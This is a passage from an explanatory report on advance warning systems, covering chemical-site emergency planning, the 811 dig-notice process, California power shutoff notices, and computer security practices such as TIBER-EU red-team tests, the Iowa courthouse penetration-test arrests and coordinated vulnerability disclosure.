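The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 sorts hazardous sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Under Article 12, the operator of an upper-tier site must write an internal emergency plan and give the public authorities the information they need to write an external one, which covers the response outside the site. The authorities have two years to write that plan once they have the information, and must review and test it at least every three years. The directive also requires governments to consider the distance between hazardous sites and homes. In West, Texas, the town had grown towards the fertiliser company until schools and a nursing home stood within range of the blast.

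Seveso III requires more planning than the American act but applies to far fewer sites. Its lower tier starts at 1,250 tonnes for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser and 50 tonnes for ammonia. West had reported roughly 36 to 54 tonnes of the fertiliser and 15 of ammonia, so the directive would probably not have covered the same company in Europe. Its ammonium nitrate was at least eight times the reporting threshold under the American act.

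Nuclear regulators go further and grade the exercises. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American regulators began requiring each plant to hold joint exercises with the state and local authorities around it, normally every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the responders outside the plant.

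An exercise tests whether a message leads to action. Controllers present the plant's staff with a simulated accident, and the staff have to recognise it, declare an emergency and alert the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. The authorities then decide whether people should shelter or leave, and show that they can sound the sirens, send out instructions and staff the roadblocks. Evaluators compare these responses with written criteria. If they find a serious failure, the responders have to correct it and demonstrate the correction. The West department had practised for ammonia leaks, but no outside evaluator had asked what it would do about ammonium nitrate.

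Exercises have exposed failures that are hard to find by reading a plan. In a February 1986 exercise at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, evaluators told the emergency staff that trucks had blocked two evacuation routes. The news took too long to reach the people who had to deal with it, and a licensing board later counted poor communication among the fundamental flaws in the plan. Shoreham was unusual because the state and county had refused to take part, so employees of the electricity company stood in for them.

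A good grade can also be misleading. In 2003, James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the emergency arrangements around the Indian Point plant near New York City for the state. He concluded that the exercises were of limited use in finding weaknesses and that the plans were more about complying with regulations than protecting people. Participants also know the date of an exercise in advance, so it is a poor test of who would answer the phone on a holiday night.

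### How much difference the inventories make

There is little evidence on whether chemical inventories prevent accidents or improve the response to them. The investigations at West, Bryan and Athens explain how information can help, but three fires are too few to show how often it does. EPA's survey counts committees and plans, not what happened in emergencies. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. The increase doesn't show that the inventories failed, because nobody knows how many people would have been hurt without them.

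Stock and colleagues withheld information about website flaws to make a comparison, but it would be wrong to hide a chemical store from a fire crew for the same purpose. Researchers could instead compare counties with active and inactive committees. They would have to separate the committee's effect from other differences, because the counties with inactive committees have tended to be rural, with different industries and more volunteer firefighters.

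### Who else may read the list

The act gives the public, as well as responders, access to the inventories. Residents can find out what is stored near them, and journalists can check whether the local committee has planned for it. But a list of dangerous chemicals and their locations could help someone who wants to steal them or blow them up. Ammonium nitrate is a worry because Timothy McVeigh used it to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. At West, employees generally knew the security rules for checking who bought ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but some did not know that the fertiliser in their own warehouse could explode.

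The law gives different readers different details. A facility can ask for a chemical's location to be withheld from the public, but the fire department can still demand it. City of Montgomery's *EPCRA Requirements* explains that a company can also keep a chemical's identity secret if it justifies the claim to EPA. This exception also applies to the reports responders receive, so they may see only a generic name, although the safety data sheet still lists the hazards.

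Officials have often been more secretive than the law requires. In a 2007 audit, hundreds of reporters, students and League of Women Voters members asked to see their communities' emergency plans. Officials refused more than a third of the requests and released the full plan in 44% of cases, according to the audit report on SEJ's website. Those who refused often cited terrorism or national security, although the law lets them withhold sensitive details. Some officials ran background checks on the people asking or sent police to follow them.

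Secrecy can also hinder responders. A neighbouring volunteer department, a school or a hospital may need the plan without being on the official list of recipients, and a resident who reads it may notice that it leaves out the local fertiliser store. But few members of the public need to know where in a building the explosives are, so it makes sense to publish the hazard and the evacuation plan and share the exact location only with those who would have to go in. Security researchers face a similar choice over unpublished software flaws, though attackers can exploit them from anywhere in the world.

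### American rules in late 2026

The inventory rules are changing only slightly. Since 21 August 2026 they have used the same hazard categories as the workplace safety rules, and facilities must adopt the new categories from January 2028, according to *EPA + OSHA* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley. Fire crews should then find the same terms on the inventory and the safety data sheet.

The larger dispute is about EPA's Risk Management Program, which sets separate rules for preventing and preparing for accidents with certain toxic and flammable substances. The program covers ammonia but not ammonium nitrate. EPA expanded it in 2017, though many of the changes never took effect, and cut it back in 2019. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) then strengthened emergency preparedness and public access to hazard information. Each version led to lawsuits, most of which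 were pending but dormant in early 2026, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to reverse much of the 2024 rule. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change 14 areas, including what information the public can get and how facilities notify communities and responders. EPA wants to drop requirements where no specific data show that they reduce accidental releases, so the thin evidence for these rules may lead it to drop them. The comment period had closed by August, and the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year. The 2024 rule remains the law until a new one takes effect.

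EPA has already delayed a related requirement. Some facilities that could seriously pollute rivers or coasts with hazardous substances had until June 2027 to prepare spill response plans. In October 2026 the agency moved the deadline to June 2030 (Carter, 2026, *EPA Spill Rule*). The change takes effect on 14 December.

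## How utilities give notice of digging and planned power cuts

American construction crews give notice of digging tens of millions of times a year so that the owners of buried pipes and cables can mark their locations. In California, electricity companies also give notice themselves, warning emergency services, hospitals and customers before they cut off power to prevent wildfires.

### From the call to the paint marks

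Anyone planning to dig, whether a contractor laying cable or a homeowner putting up a fence, first calls 811 to say where and when. The call goes to a one-call centre, which keeps a record of who owns the buried lines in each area. The centre sends a request, called a *ticket*, to every owner with lines near the site. Each owner then sends a technician, called a *locator*, who traces the lines with maps and a signal detector and marks their positions on the ground, usually in paint.

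Excavators must wait to dig while the owners of buried lines respond. Missouri gives owners two working days. California gives them the same time, and an owner there can mark the lines, give the excavator information about them or reply that it has none at the site, according to the California Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021).

The industry calls this answer a *positive response*. Without it, an excavator couldn't tell whether an unmarked lawn had no pipes under it or the locator hadn't come yet. Unlike the Norwegians after their 1995 rocket letter, an excavator who hears nothing from the gas company knows that an answer is missing and can follow up. In Wisconsin, Diggers Hotline's *Missing Marks* tells crews who find a site unmarked to report it. The one-call centre then sends the owner another request, and the owner should contact the crew within an hour to say when it will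 respond.

The centre can only notify owners on its list. The Infrastructure Protection Coalition, a group of construction and locating associations, recommended in *811 Emergency* (2021) that every state require all owners to join, including cities and transport departments. It also wanted all owners to give their positive responses through one electronic system.

One dig usually needs several answers. NULCA's *This System is Designed to Fail. We’re Done Pretending Otherwise*, an article by the locating contractors' trade association, puts the yearly traffic at more than 43.5 million requests, which the centres turned into nearly 265 million messages to owners. That is about six owners per request. Suppose each of the six answers on time 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six answer on time is:

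0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

So the crew could start on schedule only about half the time, even though each owner looks fairly reliable. Actual figures are similar. The *2023 DIRT Report* from Common Ground Alliance, the industry association that collects damage data, covers 12 states where owners marked all the lines on time for 30% to 70% of requests. For 2024, Heavy Equipment Guide gives a 38% chance that a crew could not start on time.

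Some answers are also untrue. Common Ground Alliance's *Late Locates* describes data from one excavator, who received on-time, trouble-free answers from every owner on only about 30% of requests. The doubtful answers included reports that marking was finished where there were no marks.

### Where the damage comes from

The alliance collected 221,717 reports of damage to buried lines in the United States and Canada for 2025. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* lists the ten most common known causes, which account for 86% of the damage.

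| What went wrong | Share of damages |
|---|---|
| Nobody notified the one-call centre | 22.3% |
| The locator failed to mark the line | 14.2% |
| The locator marked the line in the wrong place | 9.2% |
| The owner or its locator never responded | 4.2% |
| The excavator verified the marks but dug too close | 14.8% |
| The excavator dug before exposing the line to verify the marks | 7.2% |
| Other digging errors, such as going outside the notified area or continuing after the ticket expired | 14.1% |

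Missing or wrong markings and unanswered requests for markings caused 27.6% of the damage, more than the 22.3% that followed a failure to give notice. Even if everyone called 811, more than three quarters of the damage would remain. Some people who now dig without calling would still hit a line if they called, for the other reasons in the table.

The table doesn't show how much safer a call makes a dig. About 172,000 of the damages had some cause other than a missing notice, which is roughly four for every thousand of the 43.5 million requests. This rate is imprecise because the damage reports include Canada and many requests only renew earlier ones. Comparing it with the rate for digging without notice would require a count of the digs that people don't report beforehand.

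Damage has risen since 2023. The alliance's index, which adjusts the reports statistically and sets 2022 at 100, fell to 94 in 2023, then rose to 96.7 in 2024 and 102 in 2025. Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data* calls this a record. The alliance now estimates the yearly cost to the American economy at $83.2 billion, according to Water Online's *New Report* (2026). That is nearly three times its 2019 estimate, partly because the new estimate counts more of the disruption to businesses and the public.

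### A false answer at Lexington

In April 2025, a subcontractor contacted 811 five days before starting to lay fibre-optic cable in Lexington, Missouri. Liberty Utilities, the gas company, sent a locator, who missed a section of gas main because of an error in the company's maps. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Hanaway Announces Resolution To Litigation Following Fatal Gas Explosion*, Liberty then falsely told the excavator that it had marked all its lines at the site, and the excavator relied on that answer.

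On 9 April the crew felt the drill strike something, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Gas leaked for more than three hours before a house exploded at 7:42 p.m. A five-year-old boy died, and his father and sister suffered severe burns. Liberty later agreed to pay a $30,000 civil penalty, the most state law allowed, and to check and remap all its lines in the town.

NULCA argues that the 811 process "worked exactly as designed" at Lexington. The state sued because the marking was wrong, but NULCA has a point about the design, because the excavator gave notice and the owner replied in time with a response that permits digging. A positive response confirms that the owner has dealt with the request. It can't reveal a pipe missing from the owner's records, and here it gave the crew a reason to think the unmarked ground was safe to dig.

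Map errors aren't rare, according to NULCA. In one case it collected, a telecommunications line was nearly six feet from its recorded position, and in another, a line was on the opposite side of the street. Locators who follow a wrong map will mark the wrong place even if they work carefully. The alliance's report on 2023 includes a case study from Minnesota, where locating work has helped to correct the maps.

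The leak at Lexington lasted for hours, but responders in Dallas in 2026 had far less time. A crew testing soil at an apartment building drilled into an unmarked gas line, according to preliminary federal findings in Duke (2026). The fire department told the gas company, Atmos, about a "cut line" at 12:51 p.m. Atmos arrived at around 1:20, shortly after the building had exploded, and finished shutting off the gas at 2:41. The failure alert had reached the right company, but it could not stop the gas within half an hour. When a hazard develops this fast, people at the scene need to know beforehand how to evacuate everyone.

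### Requests that lead to no digging

Pilots can skim past an irrelevant notice, but a locator has to drive to the site. Requests are free, and excavators face no penalty for sending more than they need. Irth's *The 811 System Isn’t Failing* summarises a podcast in which Ron Peterson, NULCA's director, said that one gas utility classed 30% of the requests it received as unnecessary. These included requests for places where nobody was going to dig and routine jobs labelled as emergencies. This is one company's figure, passed on by a trade association that wants fewer requests and a firm that sells software for handling them, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

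Nobody seems to have worked out what the unnecessary visits cost nationally. The Infrastructure Protection Coalition estimated the system's total waste at $61 billion a year, but that also includes the cost of vague instructions, marks that construction destroys and the time contractors spend waiting. NULCA belongs to the coalition, and the other members are mostly contractors affected by these delays.

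A small example from Peterson is easier to check. An excavator sent 30 requests asking locators to mark all the main and service lines on each property, although each job was an ordinary trench from the building to the kerb. Each request took 40 minutes instead of 20, which wasted about ten hours in total.

Common Ground Alliance's *Next Practices Report* explains that excavators who expect delays may flood the centre with requests to protect their schedules, which overloads the locators and causes more delays. Late marking may also discourage people from calling at all, according to Heavy Equipment Guide. Both responses are sensible for a contractor, given how the system treats contractors, but they make it less reliable for everyone else. Charging for requests might reduce the excess requests, but it would probably discourage more people from calling.

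In California, renewals make up 40% of requests, by NULCA's count. Each one keeps the existing marks valid for another 28 days. There is no limit on the number of renewals, and no locator has to come back to check the marks.

Sometimes the notice is genuine but the locators can't do the work in time. One request covered about 43 square kilometres (464 million square feet), and the locators had the same two working days as for a back garden. In another case, a company serving a rural area learned of a large fibre project only after work had begun and its locators were running late on requests. The project was to last seven months, and training a locator takes four to six. NULCA wants at least six months' notice of large projects, and Arizona has begun to handle them separately, with advance planning and longer deadlines. NULCA also admits that its members accepted contracts that paid too little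 to fund enough trained staff. Two working days is enough time to send an existing employee, but if the recipient has to hire and train people first, the lead time has to cover that as well.

### Warning people before the power goes off

Strong winds can blow branches and debris onto live power lines and start wildfires. When the land is dry and a windstorm is coming, California's electricity companies may switch the lines off, which the state calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff. This reduces the fire risk but creates other dangers, because traffic lights, water pumps, phone masts and home medical equipment can stop working.

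The utility itself decides whether to cut the power. Its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), says utilities should do so only as a last resort and may review shutoffs afterwards, but it doesn't approve them beforehand. CPUC has also avoided setting a fixed trigger. It refused to set a minimum wind speed of 91 miles per hour for shutoffs by San Diego's utility, because lines might fall onto dry vegetation in weaker winds. CPUC's *Staff’s Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) states that the utility should cut the power when safety demands it, even if it has missed some of the required preparations. The utility must then list what it missed and explain why.

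Excavators have to wait for answers before digging, and usually can, because few trenches are urgent. If a utility waited for every hospital to reply before cutting power, its power lines might start a fire in the meantime.

The commission's rules give priority notice to "public safety partners", which include emergency services, water and communications companies and state agencies. Under Decision 19-05-042, adopted in 2019, utilities should notify these partners 48 to 72 hours ahead where possible. They should notify other affected customers 24 to 48 hours ahead, and send everyone another message one to four hours before the cut. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, uses the sequence below, according to the July edition of its *PSPS Event Notifications* (2026).

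| Message | When PG&E sends it |
|---|---|
| Priority | When it activates its emergency operations centre |
| Watch | One or two days before the cut |
| Warning | One to four hours before the cut |
| Pending delay | When it postpones a cut that may still happen |
| Cancellation | Whenever it calls off the cut |
| Power off | Once the power is off |
| All clear, then restoration | After the weather has passed, and when the power is back |

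Emergency hospitals receive the priority message along with the public safety partners, according to the May edition of PG&E's *PSPS Event Notifications* (2026). Households in the Medical Baseline programme, which serves people who need electricity for medical reasons, get their own versions of the watch and the warning. In *Your Guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, PG&E promises customers daily updates until the power returns. The timing of all these notices depends on the forecast, and a sudden change in the wind can mean that customers receive only the last message.

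Counties and cities may send their own warnings. The utility still has final responsibility for notifying people, so it can't assume that a county has reached anyone the utility missed.

### October 2019

In October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customers in what was then the largest planned shutoff in California's history. Its website crashed, and some people didn't know they were about to lose power, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019).

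The commission later examined three shutoffs from that autumn. PG&E had given no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, including 1,100 Medical Baseline customers, whom CBS News lists separately. Its online outage maps were inaccurate, and public safety partners couldn't get into the secure portals that held their data. ABC10 reported that the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the commission, also alleged that PG&E had failed to notify hospitals and fire departments properly.

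One shutoff alone affected more than 700,000 customers, so the 50,000 were at most about 7% of the total. By that measure, PG&E did better than most of the owners who answer 811 requests. But the percentage doesn't show which customers were missed. A household with a breathing machine counts the same as one with a full freezer, so a company that wants to know whether its notice worked has to count households with breathing machines separately.

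The website probably failed partly because the notices reached so many other people. Hundreds of thousands of customers learned that they might lose power and wanted to know whether their street was on the map. A sender who directs everyone to one page should expect them all to visit it at once. The responders' portal had a similar weakness, because partners who knew about the shutoff still couldn't get the details they needed to plan for it.

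The commission set the penalty at $106 million. PG&E had already credited customers with $86 million on the governor's orders, which left $20 million to pay, according to San Jose Inside's *California Fines PG&E $106M for 2019 Shutdown Safety Violations*. Of that $20 million, $6.4 million went to Medical Baseline customers in the affected areas and about $1.4 million to a programme that helps disabled people get portable batteries. Better messages can't replace the batteries, because someone who depends on a machine at home and has no other source of power can understand the warning and still be unable to run the machine.

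In June 2021, CPUC (2021) found that all three of the state's large private electricity companies, including PG&E, had broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs. In another decision that month, the commission noted that it had never reviewed whether a decision to cut power was reasonable. It had left that decision to the companies and held them to account for how they gave notice.

According to CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*, the same decision set the current rules, which call for better notices from utilities, judged by results. Utilities must also report on every shutoff, using a template from the commission's staff, and the commission's safety division checks whether they complied. PG&E (2025) is one of these reports and covers a shutoff on 20 and 21 January 2025. The failures of 2019 came before these changes, so they are a poor guide to how well PG&E reaches its customers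 now. The newer reports are also limited, because the utility writes them. It can count failed calls, but it may never learn that it missed a tenant who wasn't on its contact list because the landlord pays the bill.

### When the power stays on

A watch issued two days before a planned power cut depends partly on a weather forecast. If the wind drops, the utility cancels the cut, and a hospital may have called in extra staff for nothing. Waiting longer to issue the watch would mean fewer false alarms but less time to prepare.

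How many false alarms a recipient should put up with depends on what preparation costs. Suppose a clinic can hire a generator for $1,000, and would lose $10,000 worth of vaccines in a power cut without one. It should hire the generator whenever

chance of a cut × $10,000 > $1,000

which means whenever the chance is above 10%. If the clinic gets ten notices and the power goes off after three of them, preparing every time costs $10,000, while never preparing costs $30,000. The notices save the clinic $20,000 even though seven of the ten are false alarms. A household that would lose only some milk has much less reason to act, so the same notice can be worth sending to one customer and merely annoying to another.

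The calculation assumes that the clinic behaves the same way each time. After several cancellations the manager may stop hiring the generator, and then the harm from false alarms is greater than the hire fees. PG&E's separate messages for a delay and a cancellation should help a little, since customers learn that the danger has changed and don't have to guess why the power is still on.

A utility that fears a penalty for missing people has a reason to warn too many, much as excavators send too many requests. To help refine shutoff practices, the commission has utilities report lessons from every time they start the shutoff procedure, even if they leave the power on. These reports can be used to calculate how often a watch leads to a cut, and a hospital can use that rate to decide how much to spend preparing for the next watch.

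## How computer security handles break-in tests and unpublished flaws

Airports and utilities try to notify everyone their activities might affect, but computer security testers and researchers tell a few people first and leave the others uninformed for a while. Wider notice can make a test less realistic, because defenders who know that a test attack is coming watch more closely than usual. It can also help attackers, because anyone who knows about an unpublished software flaw could pass it to them.

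### Testing a bank without telling its defenders

In a *penetration test*, an organisation pays people to break into its own buildings or computers and report the weaknesses they find. A *red team test* imitates a complete attack, including tricks played on staff, and also checks whether the defenders notice. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires tests of this kind from the banks and other financial firms that authorities select. The act has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). The selected firms must run a test at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

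Banks can meet the requirement by following the TIBER-EU framework. Testers attack a bank's live systems, so a mistake could crash a payment service or destroy data. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides the people involved into five groups.

| Group | Job | When it learns of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Control team, from the bank | Runs the test and can stop it | Before it starts |
| Test manager, from the authority | Checks that the test follows the rules | Before it starts |
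| Threat intelligence provider | Researches who might attack the bank, and how | When the bank hires it |
| Red team | Carries out the attack | When it joins the test |
| Blue team | Defends the bank; includes all other staff and outside suppliers | After the attack ends |

Before the attack, the control team writes down which of the bank's functions and systems are in scope and what the red team should try to reach in each. The bank's management approves this document, and the authority checks it. The red team then writes a plan that lists the techniques it may and may not use and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The red team's contract prohibits, for example, blackmail, bribing employees and destroying equipment without authorisation. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress meetings, and the control team can halt it at any time.

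The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the detailed rules under DORA, explains why the blue team is kept uninformed. Security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, so the result would be a poor measure of how they perform on a normal working day. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls for the control team to be as small as possible. If the bank tips off the blue team, the authority may refuse to certify the test.

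A blue team that catches the intruders will think the attack is real. It may shut down critical servers, report an incident to the regulator or call the police. The control team doesn't warn the police in advance. Its members include people at the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, so it hears how the blue team is reacting. It lets the alarm spread inside the bank, because the reaction is part of the test, and steps in only if the response would damage the business or bring in outsiders who shouldn't be involved. The head of the control team then pauses the test and explains as little as possible.

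This protects outside responders from a false alarm as long as the alarm first reaches someone who knows about the test, but a burglar alarm that rings at the sheriff's office bypasses the control team.

### The courthouse in Iowa

In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and several buildings. The $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, according to the Associated Press (2019). Nobody told the county sheriff about the test. Coalfire had asked whether to inform the local police beforehand, and the courts' head of information technology marked “no”, according to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse* (2019).

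Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found a courthouse door unlocked. They let it lock shut, then reopened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. The alarm went off, and they waited for the police. They carried a letter that described the job and gave the mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm it. The testers' later court filing, *Statement of Facts* (2026), says such a letter is meant to prevent wrongful arrest for work that looks like a crime. The deputies called some of the contacts and told the men they could go.

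Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and arrested them. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes his reasons. The contract banned forcing doors open, and he thought using the cutting board broke that rule. He also believed the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One contact on the letter had not answered the phone, and another said he didn't think the men had permission for physical break-ins. McAndrew's *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* (2019) reports that Leonard wrote in an email that the building belonged to the county's taxpayers and that the state had no authority to allow a break-in there.

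The two men spent nearly 24 hours in custody and faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, according to their lawyer (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The settlement ended the lawsuit without a decision on who was right, although the testers wrote that it confirms their work was authorised.

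The same method had worked elsewhere. At the state's Judicial Branch Building, a state trooper came across the testers, checked their authorisation and let them continue, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). McAndrew wrote that in hundreds of such tests by Coalfire, this was the first time the letter and calls from the client had not secured its employees' immediate release. In Adel, the sheriff doubted that the letter's signatories had the authority to sign it. A law firm that investigated for the courts couldn't fully settle the point, because the state seemed to control security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but its authority over the rest of the courthouse was unclear.

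The investigators also found the contract ambiguous about tests outside business hours. In their view, the greatest problem was that neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had thought about the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses (Associated Press, 2019). KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* adds that the two had overlooked the risk of not telling the local police.

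Telling the deputies would have spoiled part of the test, since Coalfire wanted to measure their response, among other things. Telling only Leonard would have put him in much the same position as a bank's control team. He could have let his deputies respond as usual and stepped in if the situation became dangerous. He might well have objected, but then the lawyers could have argued during office hours, before anyone set off an alarm, about who controlled the building. The state had some reason to worry about secrecy. After the arrest, by McAndrew's account, a state employee asked Leonard not to tell other sheriffs so that the tests could continue, and he answered that he would tell all of them.

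In October 2019 Iowa's chief justice banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. He also ordered court administrators to consult sheriffs and others before approving a test contract. De Mercurio and Wynn argue that these restrictions create blind spots by severely limiting the only kind of testing that had revealed critical weaknesses. Giving the sheriff notice would have dealt with the danger to his deputies without limiting when the tests could happen. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that Coalfire would probably insist on informing local, state and federal police before future tests of public bodies.

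### From a private report to a public patch

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who discovers the flaw (the *finder*) reports it privately to the company or project responsible for the product (the *vendor*). The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a *patch*, a change that fixes it. If the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator such as the American CERT Coordination Center can pass the report on and help them agree on a disclosure date. Until that date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an *embargo*. The vendor then releases the patch, the finder publishes the details, and users install the patch.

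The finder's report gives the vendor advance notice of publication. The vendor is the responder because usually only the vendor can fix the product, and the finder decides how much lead time to give. A fixed deadline keeps a slow vendor from delaying publication indefinitely while attackers may already be exploiting the same flaw.

The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives vendors to patch a flaw. This team looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. If the vendor releases a patch by then, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch, according to Willis (2025). The team previously offered a 14-day grace period to vendors that had nearly finished a patch.

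Most vendors meet the deadline. The figures below come from Google (2015), Google Project Zero (2019) and Schoen (2022).

| Period | Flaws counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2015 | 154 that vendors had fixed | 85% fixed within 90 days |
| February 2015 to July 2019 | 1,927 | 84.5% fixed within 90 days and 12.4% in the grace period; 3.1% published without a patch |
| 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93.4% fixed by early 2022; vendors declined to fix 3.7%; 2.9% still open |

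The three rows measure slightly different things. The first leaves out flaws that vendors had not yet fixed, which makes slow vendors look faster than they are. The third counts every fix, including late ones. Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* reports that in 2021 vendors needed the grace period for 14% of flaws and exceeded it only once.

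Project Zero credits its deadlines for the speed and argues that other approaches had not drawn the same response from vendors. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. The results also may not apply to smaller vendors. Microsoft and Apple received nearly half of the reports from 2019 to 2021, and both can put many engineers on an urgent flaw. A small company that hears from an unknown researcher may react differently.

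A patch released on time protects only the people who install it. Many of the website owners whom Stock and colleagues warned about outdated software did not update it, even after viewing the report. The extra 30 days give users time to update before attackers can read the details, but some will still be running the old version when that period ends.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

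Microsoft uses its Active Protections Program to tell selected security firms about some flaws before it releases the patch. The firms can then update their products to detect attacks that use those flaws, which protects customers until they install the patch. The information can include *proof-of-concept code*, a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, which would save an attacker who obtained it much of the work of developing an attack.

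In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, for leaking the proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw, according to Cyber Security News. The company had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The suspected leak of 2025 is less clear. In May a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. The researcher won $100,000 for reporting the flaw responsibly, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified the programme's members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attackers started trying to exploit SharePoint on the day of the third notice.

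Microsoft released a patch in early July that did not fully fix the problem. The security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems. Victims included the US Department of Energy, which reported minimal effects. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770* reports that Microsoft attributed the early attempts to exploit the flaw to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China.

The attacks began on the day of the third notice, which is suspicious. But members had received the first notice 13 days earlier, so a leak could have happened at any point in between. The attackers could also have learned of the flaw from someone connected with the contest, or found it themselves. Microsoft opened an investigation, but the leak was still only a suspicion when the company changed the programme in August (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code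 with China*).

Microsoft's change applies to firms in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) dates the announcement to 20 August. The affected firms no longer receive proof-of-concept code. According to Windows Central, they get a general written description at the same time as the patch. It puts the number of Chinese members at about a dozen.

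Microsoft could make this change without identifying a leaker, because the rule depends on what a government can demand of a member. The rule therefore also applies to firms that have never leaked anything. Those firms' customers may run SharePoint servers too, and they lose the protection that early details would have given them.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM about flaws in their processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown, that could let a program read data belonging to other programs. Project Zero initially allowed 90 days before publication, according to MacRumors (2018), but the embargo lasted much longer, and the companies eventually planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

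Intel asked a small group of companies to help, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to Digital Trends. Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government team that issued national warnings about computer security. It did not tell smaller business partners either, PubKGroup reports.

The news site The Register reported on the flaws, which forced the companies to publish on 3 January, six days early. Intel told US-CERT the same day, after the press reports (Reuters, 2018). A representative said Intel had meant to brief the government before 9 January but the story came out too soon. Because Intel had left the briefing until the last few days, advance notice to the government depended on the embargo holding to the end.

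Congress asked seven companies why they had kept the flaws secret, who had proposed the embargo and when they had notified US-CERT, according to SecurityWeek. Intel answered that it had seen no sign of hackers exploiting the flaws. That would be a good reason not to file an incident report, but it is a weak reason to withhold advance notice, which is useful because it comes before any attack. Intel had not analysed whether the flaws could affect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and US-CERT could not have begun that analysis without knowing about them.

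PubKGroup considers it "a near certainty" that the Chinese government learned of the flaws from Lenovo or Alibaba during the embargo. This is an inference about how the Chinese state deals with companies and isn't evidence that either company passed anything on. If the inference is right, China's government knew about flaws in American chips before the American government did.

### How many people to tell

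Each person who learns of a flaw early may be able to protect someone, and may also leak it. Suppose 50 organisations receive the details, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them before the patch is out. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

So the chance of a leak is about 39%, even though each organisation is 99% reliable. The 1% chance that any one organisation leaks is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real figure well, because a careful attacker who receives a leak will not reveal it.

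The formula assumes independence, meaning that a leak by one organisation makes a leak by another no more or less likely. In practice, several recipients may have to report to the same government, or may store the details with the same cloud company. Their leaks would then tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one leak would be lower than 39%. If either all 50 leaked or none did, the chance would be 1%. However the recipients are connected, the chance can't be higher than 50%, the sum of the 50 individual chances.

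Recipients also differ in how trustworthy they are. If one of the 50 had a 20% chance of leaking and the others 1% each, the chance of at least one leak would be 51%. Leaving out that organisation would lower it to 39%. To get the same reduction by leaving out reliable organisations, the sender would have to drop about 22 of them.

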